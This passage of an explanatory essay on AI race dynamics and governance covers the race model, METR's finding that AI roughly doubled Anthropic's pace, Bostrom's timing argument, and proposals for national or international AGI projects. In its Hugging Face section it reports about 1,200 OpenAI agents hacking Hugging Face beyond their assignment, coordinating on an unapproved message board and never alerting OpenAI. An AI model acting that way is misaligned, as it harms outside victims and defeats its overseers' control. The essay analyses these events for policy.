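4. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it stops at *D*/*e*, or at full safety if *D*/*e* is more than 1. In symbols, *s* = min(1, *D*/*e*).

With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. If enmity is 0.5, the leader chooses 0.6, and the chance of disaster falls to 40%. To overtake, the follower would then need a safety level just under 0.3, which would give it an expected value of just under 0.3. Doing nothing gives it half of 0.6, or 0.3, so it has no reason to speed up. If enmity is 0.3 or less, the leader takes full precautions.

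The leading team would like to be careful in all of these cases, but it takes risks because a careful leader would lose to a less careful follower, and both teams know it.

### More rivals and more information

Armstrong and his co-authors also worked out what happens with more teams, and with teams that know less. In each case they looked for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own. The table gives the results of their formulas for teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2. The largest possible gap in capability therefore counts for twice as much as dropping every precaution.

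| What each team knows | Chance of disaster with two teams | Chance of disaster with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams make the race more dangerous in every row, but they can make it safer when teams know only their own capability and capability matters far more than precautions. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals than against one. If capabilities run from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 2, the chance of disaster is 1.3% with two teams and 0.5% with five.

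More surprisingly, knowledge of teams' capabilities does harm. A team that knows it is weak has more reason to gamble by cutting corners, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has to drop precautions to stay ahead. Teams that know nothing about anyone's capability can't tell whether cutting corners would change the result. Armstrong and colleagues found that ignorance is always safest, although when enmity is low and capability matters little, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own.

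Governments that want developers to publish more face a trade-off, because publishing how capable an AI system is may tighten the race between developers, even if it helps everyone else prepare. The model of the race gives no such reason to keep safety precautions secret, so a disclosure rule could reasonably require more information about precautions than about capabilities.

Armstrong and his co-authors recommend building trust between teams and encouraging them to merge. If all the teams merged, the race would end, which is one argument for a central project.

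### What the race model leaves out

The 70% in the example is not a forecast, because nobody has measured enmity between AI companies or put capability and safety on one scale. The model also covers only a single race, so no team can learn from a near miss. Armstrong and his co-authors mention other refinements they left out, such as uncertain capabilities and levels of enmity that vary between pairs of teams.

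Commenters on *AI arms race*, a LessWrong discussion of the paper, raised two further omissions. One is that an AI has to be safe in at least some respects to work in the real world. A company whose agent deletes customers' files will lose those customers, so taking precautions doesn't always mean losing the race. The race to the top also depends on this. But market pressure encourages only the kinds of safety that customers and recruits can see.

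The other omission is a government regulator. Suppose that in the two-team example the leader is ahead by 0.3 and a regulator forbids any safety level below 0.7. The leader can now take full precautions, because the follower would have to go below 0.7 to overtake. With enmity at 0.5, the leader's expected payoff rises from 0.6 to 1, and the follower's from 0.3 to 0.5. Both teams benefit from a rule that neither could have adopted alone, which may help explain why Amodei has asked for legislation that would bind his own company.

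The rule in this example can require less than full safety, as long as it stops the follower from catching up. But the regulator must be able to measure safety and enforce the minimum on every serious competitor, including foreign ones. If it can't enforce the minimum on one team, the others are back in the original race.

### Changing the order in which technologies arrive

Bostrom has proposed a more selective correction, which he calls differential technological development. Governments and funders would hold back the most dangerous technologies and speed up those that protect people, so that the protection arrives first. The order can matter even if people eventually invent everything they can. For example, the world would be much better prepared for a designed plague if it could already make new vaccines within weeks. For AI, this would mean developing reliable ways to check a model's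 goals before anyone builds a model that can hide them.

Markets probably supply too little safety research, because when a company publishes a safety technique, its rivals get most of the benefit. A government could make up for that with grants, or with prizes for any method that passes a stated test. This would partly meet Hayek's objection to planning, because the government would choose the goal without having to tell researchers which ideas to pursue.

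Correcting the market still requires choosing a goal, though, and technologies don't divide neatly into safe and dangerous ones. A technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably helps with safety, but it also makes the model easier to sell, and the revenue pays for a more powerful one. *AI is Not Normal Technology* warns about the opposite mistake, slowing defensive capabilities while adversaries speed up offensive ones.

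Automated research may change the order in which capabilities and protections arrive. AI speeds up work most easily when a computer can check the answer. It is usually easy to check whether a new model scores higher on a coding test, but very hard to check whether it has hidden aims. If this difference is typical, then without intervention AI will speed up capabilities research more than safety research, and protections will tend to arrive later.

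### How much AI is speeding up AI research

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has measured part of this speed-up at Anthropic. Its staff reviewed the company's internal data for eleven weeks and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before.

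Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scores on an index combining many benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and then, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, it got 1.4. That could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, or that it tunes them to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

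METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, but Anthropic's researchers reported "signs of life".

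A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger speed-up for the people doing the research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that they are currently working about ten times as fast. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Progress comes from more computing power and better algorithms, and only the algorithms sped up, so they must have improved perhaps two to three times as fast as before. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, algorithmic progress grows with the square root of labour, so researchers must be doing four to nine times as much work. Cotra's estimate is higher because researchers also use up the easy ideas faster. Anthropic's staff informally put the speed-up at about twelve times.

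She adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. This is much less certain than the doubling, because AI's help would have to keep growing faster than new ideas get harder to find. Thorstad gives reasons to doubt that this would continue for long.

*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) notes that Amodei called for a slower pace while METR was still working on its assessment. A company that wants to go slower but speeds up anyway looks much like the leader in the race model. This doesn't prove that the race caused the acceleration, since Anthropic also had customers to serve and a share sale to prepare for.

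Anthropic's own reporting was also too reassuring. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR also judged that the report's public version understated the acceleration.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it could help other developers go faster. That is a sensible precaution in a race, and in the race model secrecy about capabilities can make everyone safer. But it leaves the public relying on METR's judgement. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion. Anyone trying to change the order in which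 technologies arrive would want to know how that computing power was divided.

No law required Anthropic to give METR access, which counts in favour of voluntary action. But the lack of a requirement also meant that Anthropic could decide what METR checked and published.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face over several days. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating how the agents had behaved. The agents had coordinated the attack through a shared message board that nobody had approved.

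The activity that led to OpenAI's agents hacking Hugging Face began in May, and the attack peaked between July 11 and 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI has since increased its monitoring of the agents' reasoning, tool use and actions. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that the agents often recognised that hacking real companies had nothing to do with their assignment, and that most carried on. Of the roughly 1,200 agents, only a handful considered alerting OpenAI, and none did.

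OpenAI decided how closely to watch its agents, and Hugging Face suffered the break-in. This is an externality in the ordinary sense. The damage was small this time, but OpenAI had no more control over that than Hugging Face did, because the people in charge didn't know what the agents were planning.

The incident is weaker evidence about racing. A single state laboratory might also have failed to watch 1,200 agents, and the investigators' account of the message board doesn't show that OpenAI skimped on monitoring to stay ahead of a rival. The incident does show that a leading developer had too little control over its systems while they were improving quickly.

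### What delay costs

Almost any correction slows companies down, and people die waiting for better medicine. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) makes this argument more carefully than Andreessen did. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. Going without superintelligence is also dangerous, because about 170,000 people die every day.

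In his simplest model, the average person has 40 more years to live without superintelligence. With it, medicine might keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, giving a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once, launching now raises life expectancy whenever (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any *x* below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to those 40, the limit would be 33%.

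Bostrom doesn't recommend accepting a 97% risk when waiting could lower it. In his fuller models, safety improves over time, people care somewhat less about the distant future, and they dislike gambling with the years they already have. It is usually best to launch at once if the initial risk is low and to wait a few years if it is higher. Very slow safety progress favours an early launch because waiting achieves little, and very fast progress does so because the danger soon passes. Never launching is best only if the risk is extremely high and safety work achieves almost nothing.

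Delay is much harder to justify on these figures than on Kurzweil's estimate of a million deaths a year. If superintelligence would prevent nearly all deaths, a year's delay would lose about 62 million lives. To save as many, it would have to lower the chance that superintelligence kills all eight billion people by about 0.8 percentage points. A three-month delay would have to lower it by about 0.2 points. Those reductions are large, but not absurd to anyone who thinks the risk is at least 10% and that researchers are still learning a lot.

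Bostrom counts only people alive now. If future generations matter too, extinction is far worse than he calculates, and longer delays are easier to justify. He also assumes that one decision-maker chooses for everyone, although he acknowledges that the best timing differs between people. Someone old or very ill has more reason to hurry than someone young and healthy. Haggstrom, who is 58, worries in *Full speed ahead* that a race to superintelligence will kill him before he turns 65, and calls the accelerationist position abhorrent in present circumstances. A surgeon needs the patient's consent, but a company that launches a superintelligence risks the lives of eight billion people, many of whom would have refused.

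Delay means less growth as well as more deaths. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd estimates that frontier companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in 2026. He thinks competition from free models probably keeps prices below what AI is worth to its users. Pacing would let those users keep existing models but postpone better ones, and the loss from postponing them grows with the market.

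The 2026 evidence doesn't remove these drawbacks, but it changes when a delay would be most useful. Bostrom thinks safety research will go fastest once developers have the system to study, so he would often move quickly towards advanced AI and then pause briefly before deploying it. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". METR's estimate suggests that companies are already moving quickly. Pausing is harder because the leading company would lose ground to its rivals. Bostrom warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good, but his plan still needs somebody to make a pause possible.

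### Whether liability and insurance would be enough

Courts could correct the externality without a new regulator by making developers pay for all the harm their models cause. A developer knows far more about its models than an official writing rules for them. Because the law would punish harm instead of prescribing methods, companies could look for the cheapest way to be safe, much as Hayek would have wanted.

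Liability works well for a company that can pay for the damage it causes. The company in the earlier example is worth $1 trillion, so if it caused a $100 trillion disaster, 99% of the cost would fall on other people, even with the threat of a lawsuit. A large enough disaster would also leave no court to enforce liability.

A court could try to solve this by charging for near misses. Suppose that for every catastrophe there are a thousand smaller incidents with the same cause. If a company had to pay a thousandth of the catastrophe's cost after each incident, or $100 billion in the example, it would face the full expected cost while it could still pay. But nobody knows the right ratio, and a judge who set the charge too high could bankrupt a company over a minor break-in. Charges of that size would also give companies a strong reason to hide their near misses.

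If insurance were compulsory, insurers would want to inspect a model before covering it, because they would have to pay for the damage it caused. They would also charge careless developers more. The United States has required nuclear operators to carry insurance since 1957, but it also limits what they owe after an accident, so the public bears part of the risk of the worst accidents. AI insurers would probably want a similar limit.

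The Hugging Face attack is close to an ideal case for liability because the victim and the defendant are both known, and the defendant could easily afford to pay. But the break-in did little harm, so damages would be tiny compared with the seriousness of the problem it revealed in OpenAI's control of its agents. OpenAI tightened its monitoring anyway, and public embarrassment may well have done more to bring that about than a lawsuit could.

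METR's experience at Anthropic offers some support for the case for insurance. An insurer could refuse to cover a developer that withheld evidence, which would give it more leverage than a nonprofit working by invitation. It would still have to use the evidence to set a premium, which would be hard because METR's own estimates of the acceleration range from barely any to almost threefold.

### If the effects come slowly

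Some people think there is much less to correct, because they expect AI to change the world at about the speed of earlier technologies. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a presentation based on work with Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientist Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to unfold "over decades". He thinks society has work to do on catastrophic risks but is on track, and he advises policymakers to improve resilience and promote the spread of AI.

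Their argument separates three stages, as a review on the legal scholars' site Jotwell explains. Invention produces a new language model, for example. Innovation turns the model into a useful product, such as a better tool for legal research. Diffusion is the slow process of getting law firms to use it. Most recent progress in generative AI has been invention, and a company can double its rate of invention without making law firms change their habits any faster. On this view, there will be time to notice and deal with problems, and drastic measures taken in advance will mostly do harm.

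In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a follow-up to their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor write that by calling AI "normal" they don't mean to trivialise the task of adapting to it. They expect effects that nobody can foresee and think prediction gives false comfort, so they want institutions that can react quickly.

METR's assessment is compatible with much of this, because it measured progress on well-specified tasks, and a lawyer's or a nurse's work often isn't well specified. Todd's revenue figures are harder to reconcile with it. Revenue grows only when people pay to use AI, so eightfold annual growth is a fast kind of diffusion. But that growth started from a small base, and a hospital can pay for an AI model without reorganising around it.

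The bigger difficulty is that two of the dangers can arise before AI spreads through the economy. AI companies can use a new model in their own research long before their customers use it, so the acceleration that METR measured could continue while most of the economy barely changed. The attack on Hugging Face didn't depend on wider adoption either, because OpenAI's own agents carried it out from inside the company that was developing them.

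*AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that gradual effects do not show that AI is like past technologies. Its author suspects that Narayanan and Kapoor may still be right about policy, but thinks AI's differences from earlier tools are the better reason to strengthen defences.

Resilience and correction overlap more than the disagreement suggests. Governments could pay for better computer security and faster vaccine production whether AI's effects took five years or fifty, and both would count as differential technological development. But resilience means recovering after something goes wrong. A hospital can keep paper records in case an attack shuts down its computers, but nobody has a comparable backup for losing control of a superintelligence. Slow diffusion helps against that risk only if developers use the extra time to make their own systems safe.

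## The case for putting one body in charge

If competition makes developers careless, the simplest remedy is to have only one developer. A laboratory without rivals can spend an extra year on tests without falling behind. One developer also releases fewer models than five working at the same rate, which lowers the total risk because each release carries some chance of an irreversible error.

This argument assumes that the single developer is no more careless than the five developers would have been, and that nobody else builds anything. Keeping everybody else out takes a great deal of power, so people who want a single developer usually propose something close to a government.

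### One agency at the top

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) used "singleton" to mean a world order with one decision-making agency at the top. This agency can defeat any threat to its supremacy, from inside or outside, and it controls the main features of its domain, such as taxes and the division of territory.

A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a friendly superintelligence that nobody could overpower, so it need not be a tyranny. Bostrom also counts a moral code that spreads to everyone and enforces itself. People inside a singleton could pursue their own goals and elect the people who run it, as in a liberal democracy. A machine in charge might enforce a few background rules and otherwise go almost unnoticed.

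All of these could solve problems of global coordination. Two rival states may both want to end an arms race, but neither can trust the other to stop. A singleton could make both stop.

A singleton may turn out badly. If a state ruins its economy today, some of its people can leave, other states overtake it, and reformers can copy what works elsewhere. People in a bad singleton would have nowhere to go and no other state to copy, and with good enough surveillance their rulers might stay in power forever. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that life from Earth would eventually form a singleton, but that could be many centuries away, so his forecast gives little reason to create one soon.

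A central project would not start out as a singleton, because it would still have to deal with other states, but Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) explains how it could become one. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. Whoever runs the first AGI project decides whose instructions the system follows. If AGI quickly led to superintelligence, the project might be able to automate nearly the whole economy, build an army, disarm other powers and prevent anyone from catching up. Its governing board would then be a world government in practice, even if nobody had intended that.

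According to the same note, a private company is the least likely to get that far, because its own government could take it over by force. The note still argues for a government-led project, because if a company did succeed, its chief executive or largest shareholders would hold the power, and a government that stepped in at the last minute would do so hastily. Those concerns are reasonable, but the government is also the outsider best placed to shut the project down, and it would no longer be an outsider if it ran the project itself.

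### The AI Nanny

Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, proposed putting a machine in charge. His AI Nanny would delay a full singularity while people worked out what kind they wanted. It would be about as far above humans as humans are above apes, which he considered only mildly superhuman. It would control a huge force of robots and be connected to worldwide surveillance systems, robot factories, self-driving cars and home automation systems.

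Its designers would limit it by building in these goals:

- Keep its original goals, and don't become much more intelligent quickly.
- Hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.
- Help to end disease, involuntary death and shortages of food, water, housing and computers.
- Prevent technologies that would threaten its ability to do its job.
- Avoid any action that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it beforehand.
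- Listen to thoughtful people who think it has misread its goals.

Goertzel called the idea odious and compared it to government, which he also disliked but thought people needed. His argument has five premises, four about facts and one about values.

He assumes that nobody can halt the advance of technology in practice, because if one country stopped, others would see an opportunity. But the Nanny would have to halt a good deal of it. He also concedes that installing a Nanny would take either a seizure of power or more cooperation between leading governments than exists today. Governments that could agree to put a machine in charge of the world could probably agree to limit AI themselves. A defender might answer that governments would have to agree on a Nanny only once, but would have to keep enforcing a limit for decades.

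Goertzel also expected small groups to do more and more damage with less and less money and skill. That seems plausible for people who use AI, since a finished model costs little to copy. But building the most advanced models is becoming more expensive. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) projects that on current trends the largest training run will cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. Anyone spending that much on chips and electricity is easier to find than the few hundred disaffected young scientists in Goertzel's example.

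The Hugging Face attack supports his claim that people will become less able to monitor dangerous technology, since OpenAI didn't know what its own agents were planning. But a monitor doesn't need the power to rule, since an AI could watch data centres and report to human inspectors without commanding any robots. Inspectors might be too slow to stop a computer attack, but they could stop a company from building a data centre, because construction takes months.

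Most of the argument depends on the claim that a Nanny would be much easier to build than a superintelligence that could bring about a good singularity. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute objected that a safe Nanny would be nearly as hard to build as a safe superintelligence. For example, to avoid doing anything a strong majority would oppose, the Nanny would have to predict how billions of people would judge plans they had never heard of. Its instruction to prevent threatening technologies could lead it to disable any off switch. Designers who could make such a powerful machine interpret these goals correctly would have solved most of the problem of making a superintelligence safe.

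Goertzel did identify one real difference between the Nanny and a superintelligence that keeps rewriting itself. The superintelligence has to preserve its goals through each rewrite, and nobody knows how to guarantee that. The Nanny's designers would avoid this problem by building it not to change itself radically. They would still have to state its goals correctly, and Goertzel admitted that he had no perfect solution. He relied on instructing the Nanny to consider that it might have misread its goals, though it could misread that instruction too. He answered only "Oops" to the objection that someone might find a fatal flaw just after launch, when nobody could undo the mistake.

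AI has also developed differently from how he expected. He thought the first advanced systems would probably have explicit goals written by their designers. He acknowledged that an AI might be harder to turn into a Nanny if it closely copied the human brain and its designers didn't understand it well. Today's leading models present the same difficulty even though they don't copy the brain, because they acquire their behaviour through training and their developers can't simply look up their goals.

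The value premise is that a permanent or very long restriction on technology is undesirable. Two hundred years is about eight generations, and Goertzel called the number somewhat arbitrary. He suggested that people could launch the Nanny again for another couple of centuries if nobody had solved the hard problems by then. The premise would rule out one version in his 2012 paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, which would prevent the singularity forever. Unlike most other ways of delaying superintelligence, the Nanny would also work on ending disease and involuntary death, so far fewer people might die during the delay.

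Someone would still have to build the AI, and they could secretly program it to obey only them. Goertzel thought the developers would hesitate to do this, because others might torture them for the password. That fear would do little to deter a government with an army. He also recommended an open, international and democratic process, which would need an institution to run it.

### A national project

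The best-known model is the Manhattan Project, the wartime US programme that built the first atomic bombs. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a similar programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI (Gibbons 2026, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*). The commission's goal was to win the race to AGI, whereas people who support a single project for safety reasons want it to end that race.

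Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, asks how to make a US government AGI project less dangerous, without taking a position on whether the government should start one. To stop American rivals, the government might use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets it direct scarce supplies and compel companies to accept defence contracts. It could claim so many chips that those rivals could not train a frontier model. It is unclear whether this would work without the approval of Congress or the courts, and it would do little to stop developers abroad. To address foreign development, she proposes a division to follow adversaries' progress and prepare for negotiations, and a separate laboratory to develop ways to check compliance with a treaty.

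Within the project, her proposals would let many more people stop work. Any technician could stop a training run immediately, as a worker at a Toyota factory can stop the production line by pulling a cord. Longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people, and a board of civilian technical experts would have the final say. An act of Congress would make the board's decisions binding. Staff would have to show the board that it was safe to continue before training a model, after its main training, before using it inside the project, and whenever they wanted to give it more access. Each approval would require a supermajority of the board.

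Several other teams would keep the board informed. Auditors would check whether staff followed the rules, and a separate group would estimate the chance of catastrophe at each stage. Staff could report danger through an emergency channel or dispute a decision anonymously. The board would also set limits on how much research the project could hand over to AI.

A monopoly makes it easier in some ways to be cautious. Anthropic's safety policy at the time allowed it to lower its safeguards if a less cautious developer got ahead. A single project could not use a domestic rival as an excuse to do the same. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks such a project would probably have to pause at some point, since nobody can yet make a complete safety case for models far more advanced than today's.

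Much would depend on the board's independence. One of her models is the board that oversees safety at American nuclear weapons facilities, whose members the president appoints and the Senate confirms. If a president determined to beat China chose the AI board's members the same way, they would have to resist the person who appointed them. She limits the board to judging technical safety, partly to keep it from becoming too powerful, and leaves the wider danger of concentrated power for others to study.

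Gibbons compares the heads of AI companies to the American president, who alone can order the launch of nuclear weapons. In both cases one person makes decisions that could harm millions. A national AI project that answered to the president would let the same person make both kinds of decision.

### An international project

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, is a less warlike model. Its member states share the cost, and each has one vote on its council. A similar AI laboratory would spread control much more widely than a national project would. But to remain the only builder, it would have to ban outside work and keep its results secret, because publishing them would help rivals catch up. CERN has never had to stop anyone else from doing physics, and its founding convention requires it to publish its results.

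Forethought's 2026 proposal instead follows the model of Intelsat, the organisation that governments set up in 1964 to run a shared network of communications satellites. In a podcast about the proposal, Forethought's researchers say this approach treats AGI as commercial infrastructure rather than a weapon or a science project.

The project would have nine founding members. Five are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence. The others are the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to making advanced chips. The members would hire one or more existing companies to build the AI.

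The United States would have 52% of the votes, so it could win most decisions alone. Major decisions, such as what aims to give the AI or whether to release it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The United States alone, or any four founders, could therefore block one. Votes would depend on investment. Forethought worries that if they depended on population instead, a country could use AGI to create huge numbers of digital citizens and outvote everyone else.

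Most of the world would have little say. China could join later as an ordinary member, and the plan leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make that more likely. The proposal concedes that the arrangement is unjust to most of the world's population, but says it may be the only feasible alternative to letting one country decide everything.

Members would ban frontier training outside the project. Non-member countries that stopped their own frontier training would get cheap access to the project's models, a share of its equity, and a promise that members wouldn't use AI to violate their sovereignty. Members would cut off all AI-related trade with countries that refused. That threat would be powerful against a country that depended on foreign chips and models, but much weaker against a rival that could make its own.

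The other founders would also need protection from the United States. Each could shut down the project's data centres with a kill switch. The project would also encrypt the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and divide them among the founders so that two-thirds of the founders had to agree to unlock them. But half of the data centres would be on American soil, and the weights have to be unlocked for the model to run. The US government might get around both safeguards by sending soldiers to a data centre where the model was already running.

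The arrangement is meant to be temporary. Members would have to replace it within five years of reaching AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner. That limit is much shorter than the Nanny's 200 years. But whoever controlled a superintelligence by the deadline might have little reason to renegotiate.

Forethought's plan would also bring AGI sooner, because governments would pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than otherwise. The author would gladly accept this in return for more control, including the ability to stop and start development, but the trade is worthwhile only if the members do stop when they need to.

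### What governments have done so far

By late 2026 the United States had not given any body exclusive authority to build advanced AI, though officials had compared its AI efforts to a centrally run project. Chris Wright, the energy secretary, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. That November, President Trump signed an order creating the Genesis Mission, which officials also compare to the Manhattan Project.

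The Genesis Mission uses AI and the national laboratories' supercomputers to speed up science. Huxiu's *美国正式启动创世纪计划* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, reports that the energy department chose the first 278 projects in July from more than 5,000 applications, in areas such as fusion, new materials and quantum computing. The White House has committed over $5 billion. Universities lead 168 of the projects and companies lead 19. The programme is meant to help scientists use AI, not to build a more advanced model or keep anyone else from building one.

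In October 2026 Trump announced the "Super Intelligence Force", led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) describes it as a task force to coordinate federal policy. A week earlier, Trump had said that the heads of AI companies had signed a voluntary accord, which would in effect leave the industry to police itself. This approach is much closer to leaving AI to the market than to a central project.

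Ackerman (2026) goes much further in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, calling for the government to nationalise the AI companies. Nationalisation wouldn't necessarily leave a single builder, because a state that owned three companies could let them keep competing.

### One project or several

In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson compare a single project in the United States and its allies with several competing ones, looking at racing, security and concentrated power.

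Merging the western projects would end the race between them, although teams inside the merged project might still compete. The merger might not slow the race with China. The United States could gain a larger lead by pooling its chips and use that lead to pause later. But bureaucracy might slow the project, and China might merge its own projects in response. Politicians who had justified the merger as a way to beat China would find it harder to pause at the crucial moment. In the race model, a merger could make the leader more careful by increasing its lead, but less careful by increasing enmity.

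Whether one project would be more secure than several is also a close call. Forethought concludes that a single project's model weights would be harder to steal, but that rivals would try harder to steal them. The project would have fewer systems to protect and better access to the government's own defences, but it would also be a more valuable target. The added protection would do more to keep the weights from terrorists than from China, which has the skill and motive to keep trying.

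It is clearer that a single project would concentrate power. Fewer outsiders would have the expertise to notice if its developers had secretly trained a model to obey them. The project could also keep its best models to itself, whereas a company with competitors has to sell its models or lose customers. And it would work more closely with the government, since even a president with little time can monitor one project closely.

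Good design might limit these dangers. The project could do only the basic training and safety testing, then share models nearly as good as its best with private companies, which would adapt them and sell access. But the project would lack the competition that forces companies to sell, so only a rule would make it share. Forethought has seen no plan that seems nearly robust enough to stop a project from ignoring such rules once it had become hugely powerful.

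The authors' best guess is that centralising would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. They stress that they are unsure, but they tell anyone who is very confident that centralising would be good, "you shouldn't be". They also think that how well either arrangement is run matters more than the number of projects.

Some people favour planning a central project early because they think one is inevitable. Forethought argues that it isn't. Rising training costs will probably reduce the number of builders, but if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two projects can split the revenue and both make a profit. A government can also work closely with several companies through contracts, as it does with arms manufacturers.

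The authors' best guess depends partly on their view that the chance of doom from misaligned AI is below 10%, which they note is lower than many people's estimates. Someone who thinks the risk is much higher might accept more concentrated power to reduce it. The guess also depends on governments being able to restrain several competing companies. The authors considered this quite feasible in 2024, but it now looks less certain, because METR has since found that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, and Trump has welcomed an accord that lets the industry police itself. Faster progress also strengthens the case against centralising, however, because it would give more power to whoever controlled a single project.

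Forethought's 2026 proposal is more favourable to centralising. It tentatively prefers an international project to regulated private companies, because a monopoly could reduce racing and leave more time to deal with misaligned AI, and because governments could improve security. An international project's advantage over one run by the United States alone is that other democracies could restrain it on major decisions. On everything else, the United States would have a majority and the other countries could only advise.

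### Whether prevention needs less knowledge

Supporters of a central project can answer Hayek's warning against central planning by saying that they only want to prevent one outcome, and that this takes far less knowledge than running an economy. A fire inspector can close an unsafe theatre without knowing which plays the public wants to see. An authority that wanted to stop unauthorised work on superintelligence would mainly need to know who had large numbers of advanced chips and what they were doing with them. It could leave prices to the market. Bostrom's machine singleton could work this way, as "a subtle enforcer of certain background conditions".

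The reply works as long as dangerous projects are few and easy to recognise. But researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. If the amount needed halves every year, an authority that starts by inspecting every site with at least 100,000 chips would have to inspect every site with at least about 100 after ten years. Those sites would include hospitals, universities and ordinary businesses, and the authority would have to decide which of their projects are dangerous. The people who work there know far more about those projects than an inspector does, so the authority would again face Hayek's problem.

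The reply also covers only prevention, and most plans for a single body go well beyond that. The Nanny would have to help end shortages of food, water and housing, which would take much of the knowledge that Hayek said no planner could gather. A government project would have to choose between research ideas without any competitor's results to compare them with. After building an advanced AI, the project would also have to decide who could use it, for what purposes and at what price. An authority that only enforced a limit on everyone would not have to make any of those decisions, so the reply to Hayek supports such a limit much better than it supports a monopoly that keeps building.

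## The case for slowing or stopping by law

A government can leave AI development to several companies and set legal limits on what each may do. Some supporters of such limits want to prohibit superintelligence until certain conditions hold, while others want pacing, which would slow development without stopping it.

### Prohibition until two conditions hold

The best-known call for a ban is the Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. Tens of thousands of people have signed it. The institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* gives the full text, a single sentence calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is a "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely and keep it under control,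 and until the public strongly supports the decision, which the statement calls "buy-in".

Both conditions have to hold before the ban is lifted, so the public could keep it in place even if scientists agreed that a design was safe. Mowshowitz reports in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that in the organisers' own polling, 64% agreed with the statement and 5% supported the status quo.

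A law would have to settle several things that the statement leaves open. Scientists disagree about how dangerous AI is, and a few dissenters could dispute for years whether a consensus was broad. Buy-in might mean a referendum, a vote in a legislature or a favorable poll, in one country or in all of them. The law would also have to define what it forbids. Nobody can test whether a machine is a superintelligence before it exists, so a ban has to stop developers before they build one.

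In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the institute, had already proposed forbidding AGI as well as superintelligence. He defines AGI by its autonomy, generality and intelligence. A chess program is highly intelligent but narrow, and a chatbot that needs constant supervision is general but not autonomous. Aguirre thinks the danger comes from a machine that matches or exceeds the best humans on all three, because it could replace people outright. He argues that many of the dangers would remain even if researchers solved alignment. A few companies could still absorb much of the economy, and a state that feared a rival's AGI might go to war to stop it.

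His plan has four parts:

- Developers would measure and report all the computing power they use to train and run models, in a standard form that others could verify.
- The law would cap that computing power. The cap on training is meant to keep systems from becoming too powerful, and the cap on running them is meant to keep them from working too fast. Chipmakers would help to enforce both with security features built into AI chips, like those in phones.
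- Developers of systems that combine all three properties would be strictly liable, which means paying for any harm even if they had been careful. Developers of more limited systems would be exempt from this rule.
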